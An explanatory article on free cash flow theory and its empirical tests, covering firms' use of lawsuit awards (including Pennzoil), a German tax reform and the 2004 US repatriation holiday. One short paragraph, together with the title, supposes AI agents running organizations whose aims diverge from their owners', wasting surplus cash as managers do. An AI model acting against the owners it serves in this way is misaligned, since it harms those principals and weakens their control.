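# Empirical tests of free cash flow theory: cash windfalls, changes in debt, and what they imply for AI-run organizations

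## Free cash flow theory and how it can be tested

Free cash flow theory holds that managers who control more cash than their firm can profitably invest tend to waste the excess, and that debt limits this waste by requiring them to pay cash out to lenders. The economist Michael Jensen proposed the theory in 1986, during a wave of American takeovers and debt-financed buyouts that he thought the theory helped to explain.

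Free cash flow theory starts from the fact that shareholders own a large company while hired managers run it. The managers are the shareholders' agents, but their aims may differ from the shareholders' own. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) introduced the term agency cost for what owners lose as a result. It includes what owners spend on monitoring and constraining managers, through measures such as audited accounts and performance-based pay, and the losses that remain because no arrangement removes the conflict completely.

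The net present value (NPV) of a project is the value today of the cash it will bring in, minus what it costs. A firm's cost of capital is the return its investors could earn elsewhere at the same risk. If that return is 10%, a project that costs $100 and pays $5 a year forever is worth $50, because $50 invested elsewhere would also pay $5 a year. Its NPV is minus $50, so a manager who undertakes it destroys $50 of the owners' wealth even though the accounts show a profit.

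Jensen defines free cash flow as the cash left after a firm has funded every project with a positive NPV. Accountants define it as operating cash minus whatever the firm actually spent on investment, whether or not the projects were worthwhile. A firm that spends its entire surplus on negative-NPV projects therefore has no free cash flow by the accountants' definition but a great deal by Jensen's. The theory relies on Jensen's definition, but nobody outside the firm can directly observe free cash flow in that sense.

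### Jensen's argument

Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argued that managers gain from growth. A bigger firm gives them more resources to control, and their pay tends to rise with sales. Firms also tend to reward middle managers with promotions more than with yearly bonuses, and growth creates the new positions that promotions require. Jensen cited Gordon Donaldson, who studied twelve large Fortune 500 companies and concluded that their managers were maximizing the purchasing power at their own disposal rather than the value of the firm. Managers also have a reason to keep cash inside the firm, because if they pay it out, they must raise money for their next project from banks and investors, who will examine the plan first.

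Waste may do little harm where competition is strong, since a wasteful firm cannot match its rivals' prices. But competition is often weak in new activities and in businesses that earn far more than their resources could earn elsewhere. These high-earning businesses are also the ones that accumulate free cash flow.

Managers could give the surplus to shareholders by paying a dividend or buying back shares, but they would still control next year's cash. They can announce a "permanent" increase in the dividend, though the promise is not contractually binding and shareholders have little recourse if managers later cut it. Share prices fall sharply when dividends are cut, which gives managers some reason to keep the promise. Jensen took the size of these falls as consistent with his theory, under which investors value the firm less because it will retain more cash.

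Debt binds managers more tightly. Suppose a firm borrows a large sum and uses all of it to buy back shares. Lenders then have a contractual claim on the firm's cash and can take the firm to bankruptcy court if managers miss a payment. Economists call this kind of commitment a bonding device because it penalizes people for breaking their promises. Jensen called his claim that debt restrains managers in this way the "control hypothesis". It depends on managers not keeping the borrowed money. If they borrow $500m and leave it in the firm's bank account, they have $500m more to spend now and owe payments of equal value later, so their discretion has hardly shrunk.

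Jensen argued that it can make sense for a firm with severe waste to borrow so much that it cannot continue in its old form. The resulting crisis pushes managers to cancel expansion plans and sell divisions that are worth more to someone else, and the firm uses the proceeds to reduce its debt to a normal level.

Jensen acknowledged that debt also has costs, including the expense of bankruptcy. *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers*, his longer restatement of the theory, adds that a heavily indebted firm has a reason to take on projects that lower its total value but shift wealth from lenders to shareholders. The best level of debt is the one at which the cost of borrowing a little more equals the benefit.

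Debt should therefore help some firms much more than others. A fast-growing company with more good projects than cash has no spare cash to waste, and it already has to go to investors regularly for money. Jensen expected the strongest effect in firms with large cash flows and poor growth prospects, especially those that ought to shrink. His main example was oil companies after the price rises of the 1970s. He also cited tobacco, where demand was falling but cash flows remained large, and broadcasting, where licences brought in a lot of money and regulation limited how many one owner could hold.

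### A worked example

Ignoring tax, a hypothetical firm with a 10% cost of capital earns $100m a year. It has $40m of good projects each year, and its managers put the other $60m into projects that return 5% for ever. Each year's $60m brings in $3m a year, which is worth $30m, so the managers destroy $30m of value every year.

Now the firm borrows $500m at 10% and pays it all to its shareholders. After $50m a year in interest and $40m for the good projects, $10m is left to waste, which cuts the yearly loss to $5m. If nothing else changed, the saving of $25m a year would be worth $250m today. Shareholders should gain that amount when the firm announces the plan, provided they did not expect it. A promise of $50m a year in extra dividends would reduce waste by the same amount for as long as managers kept it.

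Now suppose cash flow falls to $45m. The firm cannot pay its interest, and the good projects get no money. Without debt, it would have funded all of them and wasted only $5m. If we assume for illustration that the good projects return 15%, $40m spent on them is worth $60m, so losing them costs $20m.

| Cash flow | Debt | Interest due | Good projects funded | Spent on bad projects | Value lost in the year |
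|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | none | none | $40m | $60m | $30m |
| $100m | $500m | $50m | $40m | $10m | $5m |
| $45m | none | none | $40m | $5m | $2.5m |
| $45m | $500m | $50m | none | none | $20m, plus the costs of default |

In a good year the debt saves $25m. In a bad year it costs $17.5m more than having no debt, not counting any costs of default. On these figures, debt is worth having unless more than about 59% of years are bad. If the good projects returned 30%, losing them would cost $80m, and debt would stop being worthwhile once bad years came more often than about one year in four. Debt therefore quickly becomes less attractive as a firm's opportunities improve, which fits Jensen's argument that it suits firms with few good projects.

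Existing debt keeps the firm from borrowing another $45m in the bad year to cover the missing interest and fund projects worth $60m. Stein (2003), in *Agency, Information and Corporate Investment*, a survey of this literature, compares the old debt to a tax on new investment. When lenders doubt that the firm can repay in full, part of what the new projects earn goes to repay the old loans, so the new investors cannot count on receiving it. Economists call this debt overhang.

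René Stulz modeled the trade-off formally in 1990. In his model, managers benefit from investing and always invest as much as they can, while shareholders, each with a small stake, see neither the firm's cash flow nor the quality of its projects. Because managers always claim to need more money, shareholders can't tell when the claim is true and don't supply the funds, so the firm invests too little when cash is short. When cash is plentiful, it invests too much. Debt leaves managers with less cash in both cases, so it reduces overinvestment but worsens underinvestment. In *Investment Opportunities, Managerial Discretion, and the Security Issue Decision*, Jung, Kim and Stulz applied similar reasoning to the choice between selling shares and borrowing. They argued that issuing shares benefits shareholders if the firm has valuable investment opportunities but hurts them otherwise.

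### Why a link between cash and investment settles little

Jensen ended his 1986 paper by calling the theory "rich in predictions which are yet to be tested." The obvious test is whether firms invest more when they have more cash. They generally do, but at least three explanations fit that result.

The agency account is one explanation for why firms invest more when cash arrives. Another is that they were short of outside money. Myers and Majluf (1984), in *Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions*, considered managers who know more than investors about what their firm is worth. These managers prefer to sell shares when the shares are overpriced, and investors know this, so the price drops when a firm offers new stock. A firm may then give up a good project rather than issue stock, which economists call a financing constraint. A cash windfall lets the firm fund the project, and the extra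 investment raises its value.

Myers and Majluf argue that a reserve of cash and unused borrowing power is valuable because it lets a firm avoid raising money from suspicious investors. Jensen replied that they had assumed that managers serve their shareholders, and that when managers don't, the same reserve eventually lowers the firm's value. Data on investment and cash flow alone cannot show which account is right.

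Stein's survey reduces a whole family of financing-constraint models to one expression. A firm invests an amount I, of which w comes from its own funds and e = I − w from outside. Its managers choose I to maximize

f(I)/(1 + r) − I − θC(e),

where f(I) is what the investment brings in, r is the cost of capital, and θC(e) is the extra cost of raising money outside, which climbs faster and faster as e grows. The best choice satisfies f′(I)/(1 + r) = 1 + θC′(I − w): the last dollar invested must earn back its own cost plus the extra cost of raising it. Give the firm more cash, so that w rises, and it needs less from outside. The right-hand side falls and investment goes up.

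The same expression describes an empire-building manager if f(I) is multiplied by (1 + γ), where γ measures how much the manager overvalues size. The condition becomes (1 + γ)f′(I)/(1 + r) = 1 + θC′(I − w), and investment again rises with w. But with plenty of cash, the loyal manager stops at projects that just return the cost of capital, while the empire builder also invests in projects that return less. Researchers can usually see how much a firm invested, but much less often what its worst project earned.

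The strength of the link between cash and investment does not help much either. Kaplan and Zingales showed in 1997 that a firm whose investment responds more strongly to cash is not necessarily more financially constrained, a result that Stein stresses.

The algebra also assumes that managers want more investment than owners do, but some agency models include a force in the other direction. Hu, Yang and Zhu (2025) model a manager who has sold part of the firm to minority shareholders. He can divert some of the firm's cash flow to himself, which tempts him to invest too early. But he also bears part of the cost of any investment through his own stake, which tempts him to wait too long. Evidence that managers do not overinvest would therefore count against Jensen's version of the agency account, but it would not rule out every version.

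The last explanation is that high cash flow can reflect good investment opportunities. A year of high cash flow is often a year in which customers wanted the firm's products, and they may want them next year too, so a sensible manager would invest more even at an unconstrained firm. Researchers usually control for opportunities with Tobin's Q, a firm's market value divided by the book or replacement value of its assets. If the market values a firm's assets at 50 cents for every dollar it spent on them, as with the 5% projects in the example above, Q is 0.5 and spending another dollar the same way looks like a bad idea.

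The theory, however, requires marginal Q, the value created by the next dollar of investment, while the share price gives only average Q, the value of everything the firm already has. An oil company with profitable old wells and nowhere left to drill has a high average Q and a low marginal Q. Researchers routinely use average Q as a proxy for marginal Q. If it is a poor proxy, the estimated effect of cash flow will also reflect whatever information about the firm's prospects average Q misses.

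### What a windfall should do under each theory

A cash windfall is money that reaches a firm without changing how good its investment opportunities are. If the firm's investment rises after a windfall, news about its prospects cannot be the reason. In *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994) used this idea to study eleven firms that had won money in lawsuits. The hard part of any such study is showing that the money did not come with news about the firm's prospects.

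Even a perfect windfall leaves financing constraints and agency in contention, since under both of them cash can raise investment. Blanchard and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. They studied firms with poor opportunities, where a constraint on outside finance would have few good projects to hold back. And they followed the money into every use they could measure, because the theories disagree about more than investment. For a firm with no attractive projects in its own line of business, they set out these predictions:

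| After the windfall | Perfect capital markets | Financing constraints | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in existing business | no change | no change | no change or a small rise |
| Diversification into new lines | no change | no change or a small rise | rise |
| Closures and sales of existing operations | no change | rise | rise |
| Dividends and open-market share repurchases | rise | rise | no change |
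| Executive pay | no change | no change | rise |
| Long-term debt | no change or a fall | no change or a fall | ambiguous |

The first column covers the case where outside investors know what managers know and managers do what shareholders want. The firm can always fund a good project, so a windfall does not change its investment decisions. Taxes give the firm some reason to return the money, and managers have no claim to it because a lawsuit award does not make them more productive.

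Allowing for financing constraints changes the predictions less than one might expect, because these firms lack good projects for a constraint to block. Constraints can, however, delay plant closures. Closing a plant means severance pay and accounting losses that can breach the terms of a loan, so a firm short of cash may keep a bad plant open until a windfall lets it close the plant. Constraints might also justify a little diversification, since a firm could store value in a new business until it has good projects again. Blanchard and colleagues thought this contrived, because holding cash would store value too.

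The agency column is based on the assumption that managers want the firm to survive, independent and under their own control. This differs somewhat from Jensen's emphasis on growth and leads to a sharper prediction about diversification. A firm with a lot of cash is an attractive takeover target, while a collection of unrelated divisions is harder for a buyer to manage or sell, so managers who fear losing control would rather buy the divisions than hold the cash. They would also repurchase shares selectively, buying out a large shareholder who threatens them rather than making an offer to everyone, which is why the table is limited to open-market repurchases.

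Dividends and repurchases separate the theories best. Two of the three predict that a firm without good investments will return the money to shareholders, and the agency theory predicts that it will not. Closures cannot distinguish constraints from agency. Only a rise in debt is evidence against the other two theories, and the agency theory fits either a rise or a fall. Managers who serve themselves might use the firm's improved credit to borrow and expand, or might repay loans to escape interference from lenders. Evidence from pay is open to dispute, because some economists regard a bonus after a won lawsuit as a proper reward for effort. Blanchard and colleagues found that implausible because it is lawyers who win lawsuits. They also acknowledged that few formal agency models cover all these decisions, so they derived the agency predictions by informal reasoning.

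### What a share price can reveal

The other main method is the event study. A researcher estimates how a firm's shares would have moved in the days around an announcement, given the market's movement, and subtracts this from their actual movement to get the abnormal return. The average abnormal return across many firms is an estimate of what investors think the announced decision is worth.

Jensen predicted that if a firm has free cash flow, its share price should rise when it unexpectedly pays out cash or commits itself to doing so, and should rise more when the commitment is tighter. The price should fall when the firm asks shareholders for new money. It should barely move when the firm sells ordinary debt and keeps the cash without changing its investment plans, because the cash raised equals the value of the payments the firm now owes.

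Other theories predict some of the same price movements. American firms can deduct interest but not dividends from their taxable profits, so share prices should rise on tax grounds alone when a firm issues debt in exchange for its shares. But a simple tax theory, unlike Jensen's, also implies that prices should fall when dividends rise. Investors might also take a payout as a sign that managers have run out of good ideas, which would push the price down. Jensen noted that most early event studies did not separate firms with free cash flow from firms without it. An average over both groups can support Jensen's theory only if most firms in the sample have too much cash.

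Investors' expectations are a harder problem, because a share price moves only on what investors did not already know. Suppose a debt-free firm unexpectedly wins $60m in court, and investors are sure its managers will spend the money on projects that return 5% and are worth half of what they cost. The firm's value rises by $30m. Now suppose the managers will pay out every dollar, but investors had already given the firm a 50% chance of winning. The value again rises by $30m. An event study would find the same rise in both cases, so it could not show whether investors expected waste or had partly anticipated the award. Blanchard and colleagues had this problem in their study of firms that won lawsuits, so they put little weight on share prices and looked instead at what managers did with the money.

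The question also arises for an AI-run organization, in which AI agents make most decisions about spending and investment. Its owners too would leave surplus cash with an agent whose aims may differ from theirs. Debt would restrain such agents only if the threat of default affected their choices, as the threat of losing control of the firm is supposed to affect a manager's choices.

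## What eleven firms did with lawsuit awards

A court award can change a company's prospects as well as add to its cash. A firm that wins a patent case over a product it still sells, for instance, can expect less competition and may have good reason to invest more. Blanchard and colleagues wanted awards that brought in cash without changing the firm's prospects, so they excluded most of the cases they found.

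Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer started with 110 companies that had won or lost awards, found in the indexes of the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* for 1980 to 1986. They first dropped every case where the award might have affected marginal Q. This removed 17 firms that were still making the products in dispute, 8 whose suits restrained active competitors and 4 whose suits opened new markets. It also removed 12 disputes over assets or royalties, 15 over share purchases or takeovers, 4 awards of assets or shares instead of cash, and 16 cases whose terms the firms did not disclose in enough detail.

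For the remaining 34 firms, they calculated the net award, the amount left after legal fees, taxes and payments to other parties. They kept only firms whose net award was at least roughly equal to their average annual operating income over the previous three years, since a smaller award might have had no visible effect. Eighteen firms qualified. Two of these lacked filings for the full five years before and after the award, and another five had lost their cases, which left eleven winners.

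Five of the eleven firms had sued over unfair market practices, four against AT&T and one against Kodak. Three had sued over broken contracts and three over infringed patents. In nearly every case the award compensated the firm for something that no longer affected its business. San/Bar, a telephone equipment manufacturer, had stopped making the products that AT&T had kept out of the market. Howell, which made car components, won damages for steel that a supplier had failed to deliver in the 1970s.

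Two of the eleven cases are less clear-cut. Bio-Rad, an instrument maker, still sold the product at issue in its patent suit, though it accounted for only a small share of the company's sales. Pennzoil, an oil company, had sued over a failed takeover. Blanchard and colleagues otherwise excluded such disputes, but they classed this one as a breach of agreement.

The net awards ranged from $1.6m to $2.31bn, with a median of $8.9m, or 22% of the winning firm's assets. Most of the firms were small and doing badly, and none had operating income above 8% of sales. The median Tobin's Q was 0.52, so investors valued the typical firm at about half the book value of its assets. This figure is probably too high, because share prices already included part of any award that investors expected. When Blanchard and colleagues subtracted the whole award, the median fell to 0.35 and no firm was above 0.6.

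Managers who served their shareholders would have returned most of the money in firms like these. But the size test favored such firms, because an award is more likely to match a year's income at a firm that earns very little. The median firm here had operating income of about $1m a year, while Jensen's main examples were oil and tobacco companies with large cash flows. The median firm's managers had more reason than most to worry about whether it would survive.

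### Where the money went

Blanchard and colleagues reported what each firm did as a share of its net award.

| Change after the award | Median, as a share of the net award | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Capital investment | 0.06 | Rise in average yearly spending, comparing the award year and the next with the two years before |
| Acquisitions | 1.01 | All purchases in the award year and the next three |
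| Long-term debt | 0.15 | Rise from the year before the award to three years after it |
| Dividends | 0 | Rise over the same period |
| Share repurchases | 0.29 | All repurchases in the award year and the next three |
| Share repurchases above earlier levels | 0.15 | The same, minus repurchases in the four years before |
| Cash pay of the top three executives | 0.16 | Rise from the four years before the award to the four years that began with it |

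These medians can't be added together to show how a typical firm spent its award, because each comes from whichever firm was in the middle on that measure. Some count total spending and others only the increase, and the investment figure is a yearly rate while most of the others cover four years. The firms also had other sources of money. Dynamics, an electronics company, made acquisitions worth 4.88 times its award, so the award cannot have paid for most of them.

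All three theories predicted little or no investment in these firms' existing businesses, so the small rise in capital investment does not distinguish between them. Acquisitions are more informative. The most troubled firms bought only businesses in new lines. DASA, which had made telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a credit collection business. UNC Resources, a uranium company, bought a communications carrier and started offering pilot training and turbine repairs. Berkey Photo moved into sales promotion while it sold off its photofinishing stores. The healthier firms mostly bought businesses like the ones they already had.

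Several purchases went badly. DASA disposed of two of its three new businesses within two years, and Diversified, a metals trader, put a major acquisition up for sale within three years of buying it.

Blanchard and colleagues thought that firms with such low Qs, which were closing much of what they owned, had little chance of finding better projects. This weakens the argument that the new businesses would smooth earnings so that the firms could still raise money when better projects came along. They also found that the firms' past tax losses were too small to justify buying so much just to have profits to set against them.

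The acquisitions figure still overstates the awards' effect, because it includes purchases that the firms might have made anyway. Dynamics spent 34% of its assets on acquisitions in the four years before its award and 41% in the four years after. Relative to assets, six of the eleven firms bought more after their awards, four bought less, and Howell bought nothing in either period. The increase was large at DASA, UNC, Diversified and Pennzoil.

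Ten of the eleven firms also discontinued operations in the two years after the award, compared with four in the two years before. UNC discontinued operations that made up more than 65% of its assets, including some companies it had bought only two years before the award, and lost slightly more than the award on them. Cleaning up its mining and uranium sites cost another 54% of the award. San/Bar dismissed 45% of its employees and Conrac, another telecommunications firm, dismissed 26%. These closures are the best evidence that some of the money was well spent, though they fit the financing-constraint account as well as the agency account.

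### Debt, payouts and pay

All the firms except Conrac borrowed more after the award, and most negotiated better terms with their lenders. Median long-term debt rose by 46% from its level before the award. Managers loyal to shareholders should have used some of the windfall to repay debt if their firms had no good projects. Blanchard and colleagues took the borrowing as support for the agency theory, in which managers use their improved credit to expand. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the firms' equity also grew and the median ratio of debt to total capital fell slightly. Managers who kept borrowing in proportion to the firm's capital would have produced the same pattern. Either way, the new debt did little to restrain managers in Jensen's sense, since most of the borrowed money stayed inside the firms.

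The payouts are the strongest evidence for the agency explanation. The median firm did not raise its dividends. Only Howell and the mechanical equipment maker Jamesbury paid out large parts of their awards as extra dividends (43% and 56%). Managers and their families held large stakes in both firms, so much of the money went to the people who decided to pay it.

Many firms bought back shares, but mostly from particular large shareholders, without making a general offer. Berkey paid above the market price for the 16% stake of its largest shareholder, Nimslo, which three months earlier had planned to raise its stake to 45%. UNC bought back a 20% stake from another company, Maxxam, which promised in return to leave UNC alone for ten years. Howell bought back 21% of its shares from the founder's daughter and other relatives, and another 25% from Sharon Steel, the company it had sued. Meanwhile,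 the founder's son, who was chief executive, raised his holding from 30% to 53%.

Five of the eleven firms paid out at least half of their award in dividends and repurchases combined, so managers did not always keep the cash. But the choice of recipients fits agency theory well. Managers who wanted to return money to shareholders in general had no reason to single out the holders who could threaten their jobs, least of all to pay them more than the market price.

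Total cash pay for the top three executives also rose, by 84% at the median firm. DASA had promised its chief executive 2.5% of the award before it sued, but his bonus came to 6.8% of the company's share of the award, and its top four executives also received options equal to a quarter of the outstanding shares. Blanchard and colleagues argued that even if such bonuses reward effort, managers should get a smaller share of an award than of ordinary profits, because their effort matters more to ordinary profits. Managers got a much smaller share where the award was large, 3% at UNC and 1% at Pennzoil.

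### The firms that bought nothing

San/Bar, Conrac and Jamesbury made no significant acquisitions after their awards, and all three merged with other companies within three years. Blanchard and colleagues had not expected this and suggested an explanation based on managers' fear of takeover. If the buyers that a firm's cash attracts are run by managers who like to expand, a manager who saves the cash is leaving it for someone else to waste, and his best way to keep his job is to spend it first. The threat of takeover, which many economists expect to discipline managers, would then make even fairly loyal ones wasteful.

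The three firms support this argument only loosely. They had made no acquisitions, but they had not simply kept their cash. Jamesbury built a new plant and paid out more than half its award in dividends. Conrac reduced its debt, bought back shares, and ran a restructuring program that cost 96% of its award, though some of that cost may have been accounting charges. At San/Bar, the chief executive and a director belonged to the family that owned about 30% of the company. In the year of the settlement, the company promised both of them large severance payments, which they collected when it merged a year later. That looks like self-interest, not an attempt to stay in charge.

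Howell is a fourth case. In their discussion, Blanchard and colleagues group it with the firms that made acquisitions, but their firm-by-firm figures show none for Howell, and they do not list it among the firms that merged. Its chief executive had used the award to get a majority of the shares, so he did not need to make the company unattractive to buyers.

The repurchases are therefore better evidence than the takeovers that managers wanted independence. Blanchard and colleagues concluded that managers had used the money to keep their firms alive and independent and themselves in charge. They preferred this explanation because it accounted for the most facts with the fewest assumptions, but they said their sample was too small for definite conclusions.

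### The Pennzoil award

Pennzoil received far more than the other ten firms combined. In January 1984 it agreed to buy three-sevenths of Getty Oil, but Texaco outbid it a few days later and bought the whole company. Pennzoil sued Texaco for interfering with its agreement, and in November 1985 a Texas jury awarded it $10.3bn, which an appeal court reduced to $8.5bn. Texaco filed for bankruptcy in April 1987 and agreed that December to pay $3bn, which left Pennzoil about $2.6bn after legal and other costs. Blanchard and colleagues put the net award at $2.31bn, or 69% of Pennzoil's assets.

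Pennzoil's chairman, J. Hugh Liedtke, arranged to borrow $3bn so that the company could start investing before Texaco's payment arrived, the Los Angeles Times reported in March 1988 in *Texaco Gets Set for New Life as Judge OKs Plan*. In late 1989 Pennzoil spent about $2.1bn on 8.9% of Chevron, a much larger oil company. It also used settlement money to buy Purolator, which made oil filters, according to the company history *Pennzoil Company*. Blanchard and colleagues noted that filtration was the larger of two new lines Pennzoil entered after the settlement, and that it discontinued the business two years later at a large cost. Extra dividends came to 5% of the award, and Pennzoil spent less on buying back its own shares than in the four years before. Three senior executives, who had either postponed retirement or come back from it, retired right after the award with over $20m between them.

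Taxes, however, gave even a manager loyal to shareholders a reason to keep the money. The Los Angeles Times' *Chevron Swaps Oil Fields for Its Own Stock* (1992) reported that Pennzoil could defer tax on the settlement only by investing in assets similar to those it had lost, and that the company estimated the bill could reach $600m. Paying the cash out to shareholders would have made the tax due at once. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) did not accept that Chevron shares were similar enough to Getty's oil. In 1992 Pennzoil exchanged $1.17bn of the shares for 266 of Chevron's oil and gas fields, which strengthened its case, and in 1994 it settled with the IRS for $556m, more than half of it interest. The plan saved little in the end, but managers could not have known that in 1989.

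Tax may not have been the only motive. The Los Angeles Times' *Pennzoil to Boost Its Stake in Edgy Chevron* reported that Liedtke and Pennzoil's president described the Chevron stake to shareholders as a passive investment. The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties for Violation of Premerger Reporting Requirements* (1994) alleged that Pennzoil's directors and senior managers had discussed getting a seat on Chevron's board and had considered taking part in running Chevron. If the allegation was right, the investment would be consistent with managers wanting to control more assets, and a tax plan would have been a convenient reason to give.

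### How much value did the spending destroy?

Blanchard and colleagues used a method of Jensen's to estimate whether the firms' spending paid off. They added up each firm's spending on research, capital investment (after depreciation) and acquisitions over the three years after the award. They then compared the firm's actual value with what it would have been worth if it had put that money in a bank account of comparable risk that paid 10%. The median firm was worth $31m less than it would have been had it banked the money. Pennzoil's shortfall was about $2.2bn to $4.9bn, depending on which of three versions of the calculation they used.

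The results depend heavily on the assumption about what the firm's equity would have been worth without the spending. The $31m figure assumes that it would have kept its starting value. Another version, which is generous to managers, assumes that it would have been worth nothing by the end. In that version, the median shortfall was about $55,000, practically zero, and five of the eleven firms came out ahead.

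The largest loss estimate for Pennzoil, $4.9bn, is also hard to believe as a measure of waste. It exceeds the $3.9bn the firm spent, so even with interest added, nearly all of the money would have to have been lost. But if the $3.9bn includes the Chevron shares, as its size suggests, more than half of it went into stock that Pennzoil bought at market prices and later sold partly at a profit. The estimate must also include a fall in the value of businesses Pennzoil already owned, which the method cannot separate from the results of the new spending.

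Blanchard and colleagues used the Pennzoil estimate to explain an earlier puzzle. Cutler and Summers (1988), in *The Costs of Conflict Resolution and Financial Distress*, used share prices to show that the combined value of Texaco and Pennzoil fell by $3.4bn, or over 30%, during their dispute. A payment from Texaco to Pennzoil just moves money between shareholders, so it should reduce the companies' combined value only by the legal costs. News that raised the expected payment lowered Texaco's value by much more than it raised Pennzoil's. Over the litigation as a whole, Pennzoil's shareholders gained a sixth of what Texaco's lost.

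Cutler and Summers thought the dispute might have disrupted Texaco's business. Blanchard and colleagues argued that investors expected Pennzoil's managers to waste the money, so a dollar was worth less at Pennzoil than at Texaco.

The timing supports Cutler and Summers. When the companies settled, their shareholders regained about two-thirds of the lost value. The settlement ended the cost of the dispute, but Pennzoil was about to receive $3bn in cash, so investors' fear of waste should have remained. On this reading, expected waste can account for at most the third of the loss that remained, a little over $1bn. The evidence isn't conclusive, because investors may have expected a larger payment before the settlement, in which case settling for less would also have reduced the waste they expected.

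Lawsuits between firms often lower the firms' combined value. In a large sample, Bhagat, Brickley and Coles (1994), *The Costs of Inefficient Bargaining and Financial Distress*, found that the typical defendant's shares fell by about 1% when a suit was filed, while the plaintiff's did not rise significantly. The average pair of firms lost $21m in combined value. Investors' expectation that plaintiffs would waste any award could explain part of this loss, but so could legal costs and the distraction of a lawsuit.

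### Other explanations for the results

With only eleven firms, one or two unusual ones can change a median. The lack of a comparison group may be a bigger problem. Blanchard and colleagues compared each firm with its own past. Six of the awards came in 1984 and two in 1985, in the middle of the takeover wave that prompted Jensen's theory. Firms without awards were also buying other companies and borrowing heavily in those years, and their executives' pay may have been rising too. A comparison with similar firms that had not won lawsuits would have shown how much of each change the awards caused.

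A before-and-after comparison could also understate the effect of the awards, because most of the suits had lasted for years and managers who expected the money could have started spending it early. Investors expected the awards too. Over the three days around the announcement, the median firm's value rose by only 15 cents for each dollar of the net award, and by about 30 cents over longer periods.

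The inference also relies on a low Q meaning that the firm had no good projects. Blanchard and colleagues used average Q as a proxy for marginal Q and conceded that this was "standard, but not necessarily safe". A company with a dying main business can still have an excellent new idea. They noted that the firms had also invested very little in their own businesses before and after the awards. That answers the objection for the old lines of business, but UNC's failing uranium operations are little evidence of whether pilot training was a good investment. For the new lines, the better evidence is how quickly firms such as DASA got rid of what they had bought.

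Jamesbury is the only firm that at first appears to have lacked the money for a good project. After winning $3.75m, it began to build a plant for new products, and its yearly investment rose by 2.2 times the award. It was also the only firm whose market value rose by more than the award over the three days around the announcement. Myers and Majluf's theory would predict such a rise if investors expected the cash to let the firm fund a valuable project.

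Blanchard and colleagues replied that Jamesbury lost value on all three versions of their performance measure, but the measure is too crude to settle the matter for a single firm. Jamesbury's dividends are a better reason to doubt that it had been unable to fund a good project, because a company in that position would be unlikely to pay out more than half of its new cash while building the plant.

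No later study appears to have repeated the test with lawsuit awards, perhaps because the filters left only eleven of 110 companies. Economists who wanted larger samples used other kinds of windfall. *Cash Windfalls and Acquisitions*, for example, uses a German tax reform.

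## Windfalls from tax changes, oil prices and endowments

In the decades after the Second World War, German companies acquired minority stakes in one another. Tax on the gain made it expensive to sell a stake that had risen in value. In 2000 Germany passed a reform that abolished this tax for companies, which the stock market had not expected. Companies with valuable stakes could now sell them and keep the whole price, a windfall that companies without stakes did not receive.

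*Cash Windfalls and Acquisitions* (Bastian von Beschwitz, 2018) uses the reform to test whether companies that come into cash buy other companies. The test depends on which companies could raise cash by selling stakes, rather than which ones did, because a manager who already has a target in mind may sell a stake to pay for it. In that case, the planned acquisition would explain the cash.

After the reform, the companies that could raise cash became 14% more likely to acquire another company. Their share returns on announcing acquisitions fell by 1.2 percentage points, or €12m per deal for a buyer worth €1bn. The effects were stronger where the windfall was larger. Von Beschwitz concluded that the extra acquisitions destroyed value, as free cash flow theory predicts and as Jarrad Harford had found for cash-rich American bidders.

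A financing constraint could also explain a rise in acquisitions, so the lower returns matter as evidence of waste. They don't quite settle the question, because a constrained company makes its best acquisitions first. When money arrives, it moves on to others that are less good but still worth making, and its average return would then fall without any waste.

The size of the fall makes this explanation unlikely. If the 14% is a proportional increase, companies that used to make 100 acquisitions would now make 114. For the average return to drop by 1.2 points, the 14 extra acquisitions would have to return nearly 10 points less than the others. Since buyers' shares usually move little when they announce a deal, on this calculation the extra acquisitions must have lost money. A gap of 10 points is hard to believe, so the cash probably made some of the companies' other acquisitions worse too,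 perhaps because managers with money to spend bargain less hard.

The reform may have affected managers through weaker oversight as well as through cash. When a company sold a stake, the firm it had partly owned lost a large shareholder who might have monitored its managers. Many German companies both held such stakes and had such shareholders, so weaker oversight could explain some of the bad acquisitions. The link between bad acquisitions and the size of the windfall counts against this explanation, because a company's oversight depends on who sold its own shares, not on how much it could get for the stakes it held.

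These companies already owned the stakes, so the reform made them richer by less than the amount they raised. It mostly turned assets that were costly to sell into cash that managers could spend. Two changes in American tax law did much the same for profits that companies held abroad.

### The tax holiday of 2004

Until 2018 the United States taxed its companies' foreign profits only when they brought the money home. A company that earned $100 abroad and paid $20 in tax there owed another $15 when it brought the money back, to make up the American rate of 35%. Companies with business in low-tax countries therefore had reason to leave their profits abroad. In 2004 Congress offered a tax holiday that temporarily cut the rate to about 5%. Companies brought home $299bn in 2005, up from an average of $62bn a year in 2000–2004.

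Members of Congress predicted that the holiday would create more than 500,000 jobs in two years, assuming that a lack of financing was holding back the companies' projects in the United States. The Treasury's list of permitted uses for the money included hiring, research and capital spending but not dividends, share repurchases or executive pay.

Blouin and Krull (2009) found that companies that used the tax holiday had fewer investment opportunities and higher free cash flow than companies that did not. This made them closer to the kind of company that worried Jensen, and the holiday gave their managers a chance to waste money if they were inclined to.

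Dharmapala, Foley and Forbes (2011), in *Watch What I Do, Not What I Say*, used confidential government data that separate the companies' American operations from their foreign ones. A company decides how much to bring home at the same time as it decides what to spend, so comparing the two directly would not show which caused which. Dharmapala and colleagues therefore relied on two facts about each company from before the holiday: whether it faced a high tax bill on bringing profits home, and whether it owned a holding company or an affiliate in a tax haven. Companies with both features raised their average repatriations from $23.4m in 2004 to $122m in 2005, while the rest went from $17.2m to $31.9m. They then used an instrumental variables method, measuring how spending changed with the part of each company's repatriation that these features predicted.

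Each extra dollar brought home during the tax holiday was estimated to raise capital spending in the United States by less than one cent. The margin of error was about 25 cents either way, which rules out a large effect but not a modest one. Wages, research, debt, acquisitions and chief executives' pay did not change significantly either. Payouts to shareholders rose by 92 cents per dollar in the main estimate and by 60 cents in another, mostly through repurchases. Companies that used the holiday brought home $207bn more than in the year before and paid out $139bn more, or 67 cents per dollar, which falls between the two estimates.

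The Treasury barred companies from paying out repatriated money to shareholders, but they could legally get around this by spending it on investment they had already planned and paying shareholders the money they had set aside for that investment.

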